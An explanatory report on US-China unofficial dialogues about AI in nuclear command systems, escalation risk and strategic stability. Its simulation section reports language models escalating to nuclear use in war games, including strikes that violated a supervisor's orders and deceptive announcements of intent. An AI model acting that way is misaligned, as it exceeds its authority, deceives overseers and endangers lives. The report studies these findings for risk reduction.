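# US-China Track II dialogues on AI, nuclear command and strategic stability

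## What the dialogues are and the nuclear ideas behind them

Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts who hold no government office have met to discuss how military uses of artificial intelligence could draw their countries into war, possibly nuclear war. The best-known series is run by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

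Participants want both governments to prepare for a case in which an AI system interferes with one country's nuclear command network and that country's government has minutes to judge whether its rival ordered it. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that the country under attack might struggle to tell a deliberate order from a malfunction, an autonomous system exceeding its instructions, or a takeover by an intruder. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how retaliation could follow even if neither country meant to attack. One country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and officers on the other side mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A government planning a nuclear strike might also plausibly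 begin by disabling its rival's command network, so a wrong guess here could do far more harm than a wrong guess about an attack on a bank.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track II talks include only private experts and former officials. The Brookings-Tsinghua series is Track II. Colin Kahl, who introduced the series at a public event held by Brookings (2025), is typical of the American side. He is a Stanford professor and Brookings scholar who was previously undersecretary of defense for policy.

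Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a different kind of meeting, a Track 1.5 dialogue held in August 2026. About 40 people attended, including Chinese officials, scholars and American business figures. One of the two hosts was a department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told the paper that the format lets people discuss sensitive issues, explore what policy might allow and take workable proposals back to the departments that make decisions.

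Track II also lets governments test ideas without committing to them. When an official suggests an idea, the other side may treat it as a concession, and opponents at home may treat it as a weakness. A professor can suggest the same idea without these risks. The government can then adopt it if the reaction is good, and has no policy to retract if the reaction is bad. For example, when Reuters reported on the proposals that Sisson and Jiang published in September 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed them or needed to reject them. However, agreement among experts binds nobody, and a foreign listener can find it hard to tell whether a well-connected expert is passing on an official view or a private one.

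### The nuclear command chain

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, communication links, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry a leader's nuclear orders. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that American planners require NC3 to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

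The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy listed five official functions of NC3, from warning of an attack to directing the forces. Thinking of NC3 as a sequence of five steps (detect, assess, decide, transmit, launch) makes it easier to see where software is used. The details below describe the American system, because much less is public about China's.

**Detect.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missile. In American practice, commanders trust a warning only when two independent kinds of sensor agree, a rule called "dual phenomenology". Early-warning radars designed in the 1950s already filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites matched heat signatures automatically too. Machine learning might be better at telling a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight.

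**Assess.** Officers and senior officials join a series of scripted conference calls to determine whether the attack is real and what it consists of. Software could merge the satellite, radar and intelligence feeds into one picture. Hays thinks good software might even give them more time, since clearer data would let more people confer for longer. But an adversary could poison the software's training data, and a false alarm could spread from one allied network to the next. The Pentagon is also adding many cheaper satellites that lack nuclear certification, the formal process meant to ensure that a system behaves exactly as intended. Nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry. The case that worries Sisson and Jiang falls mostly in this link, because the question in that case is who did it and on whose orders.

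**Decide.** Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communication equipment, and the president chooses from options that planners have prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. Software could support the decision by simulating how the adversary would react to each option or by suggesting options that the staff had missed. A human would still choose, but the software would have influenced the available options, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

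**Transmit.** Commanders send the order as a short encrypted message over several separate routes, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. AI tools could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute the message faster than a human operator. An enemy could also use AI to jam these routes.

**Launch.** Crews check that the message is genuine, and two people must act independently to launch. Electronic locks on most of the weapons open only for authenticated commands. Software could help verify the codes and spot tampering. Hays points out that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process, so they are a poor match for systems built for speed.

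Because of secrecy, how much AI is in the chain today is partly guesswork. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume its main uses are maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. The direction is clearer, since General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. The image of a machine that launches missiles by itself is therefore a poor guide to the problem. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes in a 2026 overview that governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though without formal commitments. The 2024 affirmation by Presidents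 Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons addresses the "decide" link, but most of the plausible uses of AI are in the other four.

How long a leader has to decide on a nuclear launch depends on the situation. Hays estimates 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from nearby submarines. Those minutes matter most if a leader wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land. In other situations, leaders may have days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over. Waiting is safer if the warning may be false, but a government can risk waiting only if it is confident that enough of its weapons will survive.

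### Second strikes and strategic stability

That confidence rests on a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. When both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable. Each can still destroy the other after being struck first, so neither gains by striking. Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" to mean the condition in which neither side has reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

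A little arithmetic shows what the condition depends on. The number of warheads that reach their targets in retaliation is roughly

N × s × c × (1 − d)

where N is the number of warheads before the attack, s the share that survives it, c the share of survivors that still receive their orders, and d the share that missile defenses stop. Take 620 warheads, SIPRI's estimate for China, and suppose purely for illustration that a tenth survive and all of these get their orders. With no defenses, 62 arrive. With defenses that stop half, 31 do. If an attack on the command network has also cut off half of the surviving launchers, the figure drops to about 15.

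Because the terms multiply, a government can believe its deterrent is weakening even when all its warheads are intact. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would lower s. A cyber operation against NC3 lowers c, which is why interference with a command network is alarming even if it destroys nothing. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, assess AI's effects on command systems and on second-strike credibility as separate risks, though both could easily arise in the same crisis.

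Some weapons also make it harder for leaders to wait before launching. Kristensen and Korda explain that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos. Leaders who fear losing their silo-based missiles may therefore feel pressed to fire them first. Submarines ease that fear because they are hard to find, but if they patrol close to an enemy's coast, their missiles give the enemy less warning time.

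Since May 2026, both governments have also used "strategic stability" to describe the US-China relationship as a whole. The Xinhua report *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) refers to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and lists trade, healthcare and food security among the matters it covers. In this sense the phrase is a political slogan about keeping competition within bounds, so a communiqué that promises strategic stability may contain no nuclear commitment. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, used the phrase in a sense much nearer the older one when he told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability. He was speaking about weapons and the risk of miscalculation.

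### How the two countries differ

The two arsenals are still far apart in size. Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| Nuclear warheads | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage, available for use | 1,930 | 586 |
| Military stockpile (the two rows above) | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantling | 1,342 | none |
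| Total | 5,042 | 620 |

China's stockpile is about a sixth of the American one. The figure of 34 deployed warheads is especially uncertain because it is based partly on private statements by US officials. No treaty caps either arsenal. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it.

China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. Outsiders have begun to ask how the pledge fits with China's nuclear buildup. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by about 20 warheads during 2025, and China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It also believes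 China is working towards what it calls "early warning counterstrike", which means launching its own missiles before incoming ones land. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes.

Launching on warning is consistent with a no-first-use pledge only if the warning is correct and the other side has already fired. A Chinese launch in response to a false alarm would be a first strike, even if no one in Beijing intended one. For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and it still does with most of them, which leaves time to discover an error. As it moves some forces to higher readiness, more depends on the "detect" and "assess" links.

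The United States has never made such a pledge, and its current plans lean towards more options for limited nuclear use. In 2026 the Pentagon began a "nuclear strategy review" in place of the formal posture review, last completed by the Biden administration in 2022. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary who leads the new review, spoke in August of giving the president "credible, rational nuclear options" (Arms Control Association, 2026). Taiwan is part of the background. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* cites a 2022 report in which Colby and a co-author recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defense industry. Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, says that the review puts deterrence first and that more tactical launchers would make an adversary slower to consider nuclear use.

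Whether Washington accepts mutual vulnerability with China is harder to determine, because successive administrations have avoided saying so. One reason for doubt is "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. In the formula above, damage limitation is an attempt to reduce s. Colby wants to place less emphasis on this mission without necessarily dropping it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). That change would bring the United States closer to accepting China's ability to launch a second strike.

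The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*, a report on the planned missile shield for the American homeland, cites a May 2025 joint statement in which Russia and China accused the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate. According to a War on the Rocks essay, the shield's supporters respond that Russia and China were developing their new missiles long before the shield was planned.

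Some Americans would drop the idea of mutual vulnerability. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, argues that it no longer applies when there are three nuclear peers, since any two of them together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. The argument depends on Russia and China acting jointly, so it has less force for a crisis with China alone. Unless American defenses are close to perfect, Chinese missiles can reach American cities whether or not Washington accepts mutual vulnerability. Official acceptance could still change how Beijing reads American intentions, which is important if Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, is right that widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does.

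### The evidence

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether unofficial talks can reduce these dangers. Studies of escalation, many of them based on war games and simulations, can show how a real crisis might go wrong but not how likely that is. The published record of the Track II meetings shows what experts from both countries agreed on, though it does not prove that either military changed its plans. Official statements carry more authority than any academic paper, but they are short and loosely worded, and most of the facts needed to check them are classified.

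## Studies of how AI could cause nuclear escalation

### Attacks on shared systems

Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, communication links or bases, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this problem entanglement. In a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, he argued that it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one even if neither government wanted that.

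In a conventional war with the United States over Taiwan, China would have an ordinary military reason to blind the American satellites that watch for nuclear launches, because they can also spot conventional missiles and alert the defenses against them. But a country planning a nuclear strike would want to blind them too, and officials in Washington could not tell which reason China had. If they put nuclear forces on higher alert to be safe, Chinese officers may read the alert as preparation for an American first strike. Acton calls the first mistake in this chain "misinterpreted warning". A cyberattack could start the same chain without destroying anything, because an intruder who only wants to read a network's messages often needs the same access as one who wants to shut it down.

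China's conventional and nuclear forces are also entangled. Its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American strikes on these missiles to protect aircraft carriers could destroy part of China's nuclear force. In a SIPRI study, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) cites research suggesting that China gathers early-warning data at joint theater command posts, which would also help run the conventional war. A nuclear launch order would probably skip those posts and go straight from China's top military body to the launch units. American strikes on the posts might therefore leave China able to retaliate but less able to tell whether it was under nuclear attack.

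AI gives both militaries a reason to share more systems between their conventional and nuclear forces. The Pentagon is building a network that uses AI to sort data from every branch of the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that one of the project's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control into the network. Commanders would have more complete information, but an enemy in a conventional war would have more reason to attack systems that also serve nuclear forces.

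Acton bases his argument on how the systems work, since no war has yet escalated this way. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against his argument. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. China could not rule out a nuclear strike after an American attack.

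### False warnings and automation bias

A leader could also order a nuclear strike because of a false warning. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms.

In an invented example, the chance of a real attack at each check is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. Ten million checks would include about 100 real attacks, and the system would catch about 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The table shows how the results change when one of these assumptions changes.

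| Change to the invented example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| No change | about 1% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | about 9% |
| A crisis raises the odds of attack to 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two independent sensors must both raise the alarm | about 91% |

Even if false alarms were cut by 90%, more than nine in ten alarms would still be false. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, as American practice does, helps far more, but only if the sensors err independently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's military is weakening this check by trying to react faster and to fuse data from several sensors. If one AI model turns satellite and radar data into a single judgment, a flaw in that model can make both checks fail at once.

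On 26 September 1983, the computers of a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, told his superiors it was a malfunction. Ground radars had detected nothing, and he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, which the computers did not take into account. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

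Automation bias is unchecked trust in computers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. One of their case studies is air defense. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question the classification.

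Short warning times would put a nuclear commander in a similar position. A president could launch missiles because of a false warning even if both countries honored the 2024 affirmation, since a human would still have made the decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues more broadly that the main danger in military AI comes from people relying on it too much.

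How much people rely on AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, the riskiest period may be the first years after a military adopts a new system.

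But the participants were members of the public, and they risked nothing by being wrong. Other research suggests that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, which could lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning. A May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, was somewhat more realistic. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that it suggests training could reduce automation bias, though he added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. Neither experiment tested the officers who would assess a nuclear warning.

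### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI could make China's mobile missile launchers and both countries' submarines easier to find, because software can search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than human analysts.

Speed matters because the targets move. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometers per hour (the numbers are again invented) and a satellite sees it once an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometers by the next pass. If a group of satellites sees it every five minutes and software identifies it at once, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but they can also hide in tunnels or among decoys.

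Chinese scholars have worried about this for years. Saalman summarizes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for the Tsinghua center that co-hosts the talks with Brookings. Chen and Zhu argued that AI could cause instability by making a country's ability to retaliate less credible, even without destroying it. Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive may feel pressure to fire first, or may rush unsafe AI systems into service to catch up. The defender can try to deceive the enemy's software or attack its sensors, but attacking the sensors brings back the problem of entanglement.

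The United States, which has the larger arsenal, has similar fears. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose US missile submarines, and suggested exploring mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. Chinese companies are developing underwater drones that might help find submarines. In 2022 a Chinese satellite with AI on board reportedly tracked a US aircraft carrier, but a carrier is much easier to track than a submerged submarine.

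Horowitz (2026) connects these fears to the danger of false warnings. He argues that the more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, better American tracking could push China to automate more of its warning and response. Horowitz says it is too early to be certain. Public sources also do not show how much of the other side's hidden force either military can find. But Chen and Zhu's argument requires only that a government fear its hidden forces can be found, and a government may assume the worst about a rival's secret abilities.

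### Crisis simulations with language models

Several teams have tested how large language models act in simulated nuclear crises. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models the roles of national leaders and had another model describe the consequences of their actions. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behavior in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

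Payne (2026) ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players secretly chose from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated a quarter of the time.

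The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a player who gained enough won, so conceding usually led to defeat. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

Payne's more useful result may be that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. A military that tested such a model only in slow-moving scenarios could badly misjudge how it would act under a deadline. Payne concedes that the games with a time limit also had different storylines, so the limit may not fully explain the difference.

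Models look much more restrained when nothing rewards escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap between the two studies. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in almost half of such games. Payne's scoring rules probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

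Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in a different order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use pledge.

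Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. Its game simulated a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. A total of 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. Players first set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. Then they learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and chose how to respond. The game offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models'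 choices.

The researchers told some teams of human experts that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither detail measurably affected the experts' recommendations, though with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. The result still suggests that experts setting rules for an AI weapon may pay too little attention to its reliability.

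In all these simulations, the model either makes the decision or answers a question that no human then acts on. This is their biggest limitation as evidence about real commanders. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In practice an officer would read the model's advice, compare it with other information and perhaps reject it, and none of these studies measured that. Most of the studies also used English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, so the results may not hold for a Chinese officer using a model in Chinese. The simulations are a good reason not to trust an untested model in a crisis, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a crisis is to go nuclear.

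### AI in the two countries' nuclear systems

How much this matters today depends on where the two militaries already use AI. Saalman searched official documents, technical journals, company announcements and news reports for evidence. Most of the clearest American examples have little to do with the decision to launch, such as drones that collect data on the surface of B-52 bombers to speed up maintenance. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident submarine missile, but the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists communication terminals and other parts of NC3 among the systems that might use AI.

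The Chinese work closest to nuclear warning dates from 2015, when a state-owned missile maker began using deep learning to recognize targets and combine data from several radars. In 2020, Chinese military units and state companies ordered AI software for satellites, including tools for image analysis. Chinese military researchers have connected an experimental AI system to Baidu's Ernie Bot, and the armed forces use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for non-combat support. But a purchase order is evidence only of what a military wanted, and may be weak evidence of what it now relies on.

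Saalman's summary makes stronger claims than the evidence in the body of the study supports. The summary lists precision guidance among the functions that AI enhances and says that China has integrated it into the DF-26. The body says only that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. For several other weapons, Saalman infers the use of AI from what the weapon needs to do. The study is therefore more useful for identifying where AI could matter than for proving where it is in use. It does not establish that either country relies on AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is real.

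### The case that AI could make nuclear war less likely

Some Chinese scholars who worry about AI also think it could reduce nuclear risks. Chen and Zhu argued that when nuclear powers distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. A president who can see that China's launchers are still in their garrisons has less reason to assume that China is preparing to attack. They added that AI could help inspectors check that countries are keeping disarmament agreements. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce the chance of misjudgment.

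This view has a good technical basis. Software that recognized reflected sunlight might have spared Petrov from having to decide whether the alarm was real. Hays suggests that clearer data could give leaders extra minutes to confer. AI could also protect the command network from intruders and help a country hide its launchers, both of which would make it safer to wait before responding. Automation bias may fade as people gain experience with AI, as Horowitz expects.

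Leaders would get those extra minutes only if militaries used the time saved by faster software to deliberate, rather than planning to respond sooner. The Jamestown Foundation describes the Chinese military as putting great weight on reaction speed, which suggests that it might plan to respond sooner.

Testing is also difficult. Engineers have many recordings of ordinary missile tests and false alarms but none of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to rely on simulations for the event that matters most. An enemy would also be trying to fool the system in ways they had not simulated. It is therefore easier to justify using AI to flag likely errors than using it to replace a second, independent sensor.

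The case is weakest for reconnaissance. A satellite image that shows Washington that China's launchers are not preparing to fire also shows where they are, and China cannot allow the first use while preventing the second. A filter for false alarms does not have this problem, because it threatens nobody and China would benefit if American warning systems made fewer mistakes.

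## What the unofficial talks have discussed and produced

### How the series began and how it works

The Brookings-Tsinghua series grew out of a conversation at Tsinghua's annual World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. After a session on AI, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, described the exchange in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the series for Brookings, recalled that talk of an AI arms race was already common in both capitals, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. He hoped the two leading powers would agree on norms that other countries would then adopt, as he believes happened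 with nuclear nonproliferation.

The first round took place in Beijing that October. Fu led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. The teams met again in Munich in February 2020 and online that October, after the pandemic had stopped travel. Colin Kahl later took over the American team. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, funded the talks.

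Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the teams continued to hold two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst, and chose third countries for in-person meetings. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

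The teams published nothing for the first 14 months. Meserole thinks it helped that the talks were private and that the teams had got to know each other over dinner before the pandemic forced them online. He also values a set of memos in which each team explained how it thought AI systems fail. If American officers believe China does not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons, they have a reason to hurry and skip safety work too. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the problem.

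Later the teams worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them and did not specify which country had caused the accident, so that nobody had to defend their own side. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to contain a conventional war in which an AI system had made a mistake. Other scenarios covered autonomous weapons, autonomous technology in space and the deep ocean, and language models that support decisions in battle. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side worried about most.

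By early 2025 the Chinese experts at the meetings were more doubtful than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human thinking) would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, did not believe the methods then in use would lead to it. Schneider replied that what leaders believe may matter more than who is right, because a government that thinks it has such a system may hand decisions over to it.

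### From the 2020 essays to the 2024 list

The teams first spoke publicly about the talks in December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) published a pair of essays in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The talks had covered four subjects: targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack, human oversight and how to avoid escalation, limits on the data used to train weapons, and what the two countries could do to build international norms. Allen asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, since a weapon trained on bad data might mistake civilians for soldiers.

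Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was unachievable and preferred to apply existing international law to these weapons. The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that governments could say how much human involvement each level needs. Allen reported agreement that people should oversee AI-enabled weapons and that the weapons should comply with the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

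Neither essay proposed a rule for nuclear weapons, although the organizers were thinking about the subject. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels wrote on behalf of one sponsor that the use of AI in nuclear command and control was a mounting concern.

In April 2024, the American side published a list of shared views in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that included a new principle on nuclear weapons. Both teams agreed that humans must control the final decision to use them and be responsible for it. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle seven months later, though the timing alone does not prove that they took it from the experts. The list's other two principles, on human oversight and the laws of war, repeat Allen's essay almost word for word, so the published agreement had grown by one principle in more than three years.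 The nuclear principle was the most important of the three, but also the easiest to accept, since neither country was proposing to let a machine order a nuclear strike.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams also kept finding that they used the same words for different things. Xiao was encouraged that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took a less ambitious approach, each writing its own glossary so that readers could compare the two. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary in August 2024. It draws on US government documents where it can but has no official standing. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

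Xiao and Zhu say that the teams reached consensus on 25 terms. This consensus was probably more about which terms to define than about what they mean, because according to the American account of the first six terms, the teams compared their governments' definitions and did not try to write shared ones.

One of those six terms was "autonomous weapons systems". The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can still override it. China's government uses a much narrower definition. Its 2018 position paper for UN talks on these weapons listed five features, including that no human takes part at any point in the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch is therefore an autonomous weapon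 under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. China could sign a ban on "autonomous weapons" under its own definition and give up very little.

The teams also failed to agree on how autonomy differs from intelligence. The Americans define autonomy as the ability to reach goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and they define an unmanned system's intelligence largely by how autonomous it is. Xiao and Zhu would classify weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence. The distinction could matter for arms control, since a naval mine acts alone without being intelligent, and a language model that advises a general may be highly intelligent without controlling anything.

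"Meaningful human control" is closer to the nuclear problem. The American definition requires that operators make a conscious and informed decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. The definition concerns people who operate weapons, but it would be a demanding standard for a president too. A president who has minutes to decide and sees only information filtered by one AI system might order a launch without knowing enough to judge whether it is lawful.

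Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the group that worked on terminology, said the group discussed this term both to reach a common definition and to understand how each country's technical traditions and security culture shape its view of AI. The discussions did not produce an agreed test of whether a human is really in control, though they may be useful to scholars.

### A model of an AI crisis

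*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the most detailed joint publication, opens with Sisson's model of a crisis, followed by responses from Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center. Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: something sets it off, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can start the cycle again.

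A crisis can start with a technical failure or a government's decision. Sisson distinguishes errors that engineers can find, those they cannot, and signals distorted by natural conditions, such as the sunlight that triggered a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983. Governments can also disrupt or destroy something, either deliberately or because someone acted accidentally or without permission. The injured country sees only the damage and has to infer the cause.

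Sisson would like the two countries to agree on which of these causes to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI crisis. Planners could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the technology closest to deployment. Sun prefers to start with technology that is nearly ready while watching for less mature systems that suddenly catch up. Sisson concedes that there is no good reason to trust one method over another, so the two governments can use the model to organize a discussion but not to decide where to begin.

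Kahl doubts that either country could check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Software for cyberattacks may sit on civilian or military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks the same as one that does not. Inspectors would need so much access that their visits would resemble espionage. Kahl therefore favors steps that need little or no inspection, such as giving advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and exchanging testing procedures but not code. He also proposes an agreed way to confirm that a voice or text message on an official channel is not an AI forgery, and adding to the 2024 affirmation a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3.

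Sun is more worried about what "human control" means in practice. Sun writes that in many systems that officially keep a human in the loop, the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. Sun also thinks it is impractical to separate nuclear from conventional systems, and would rather improve ways to judge intent during a crisis.

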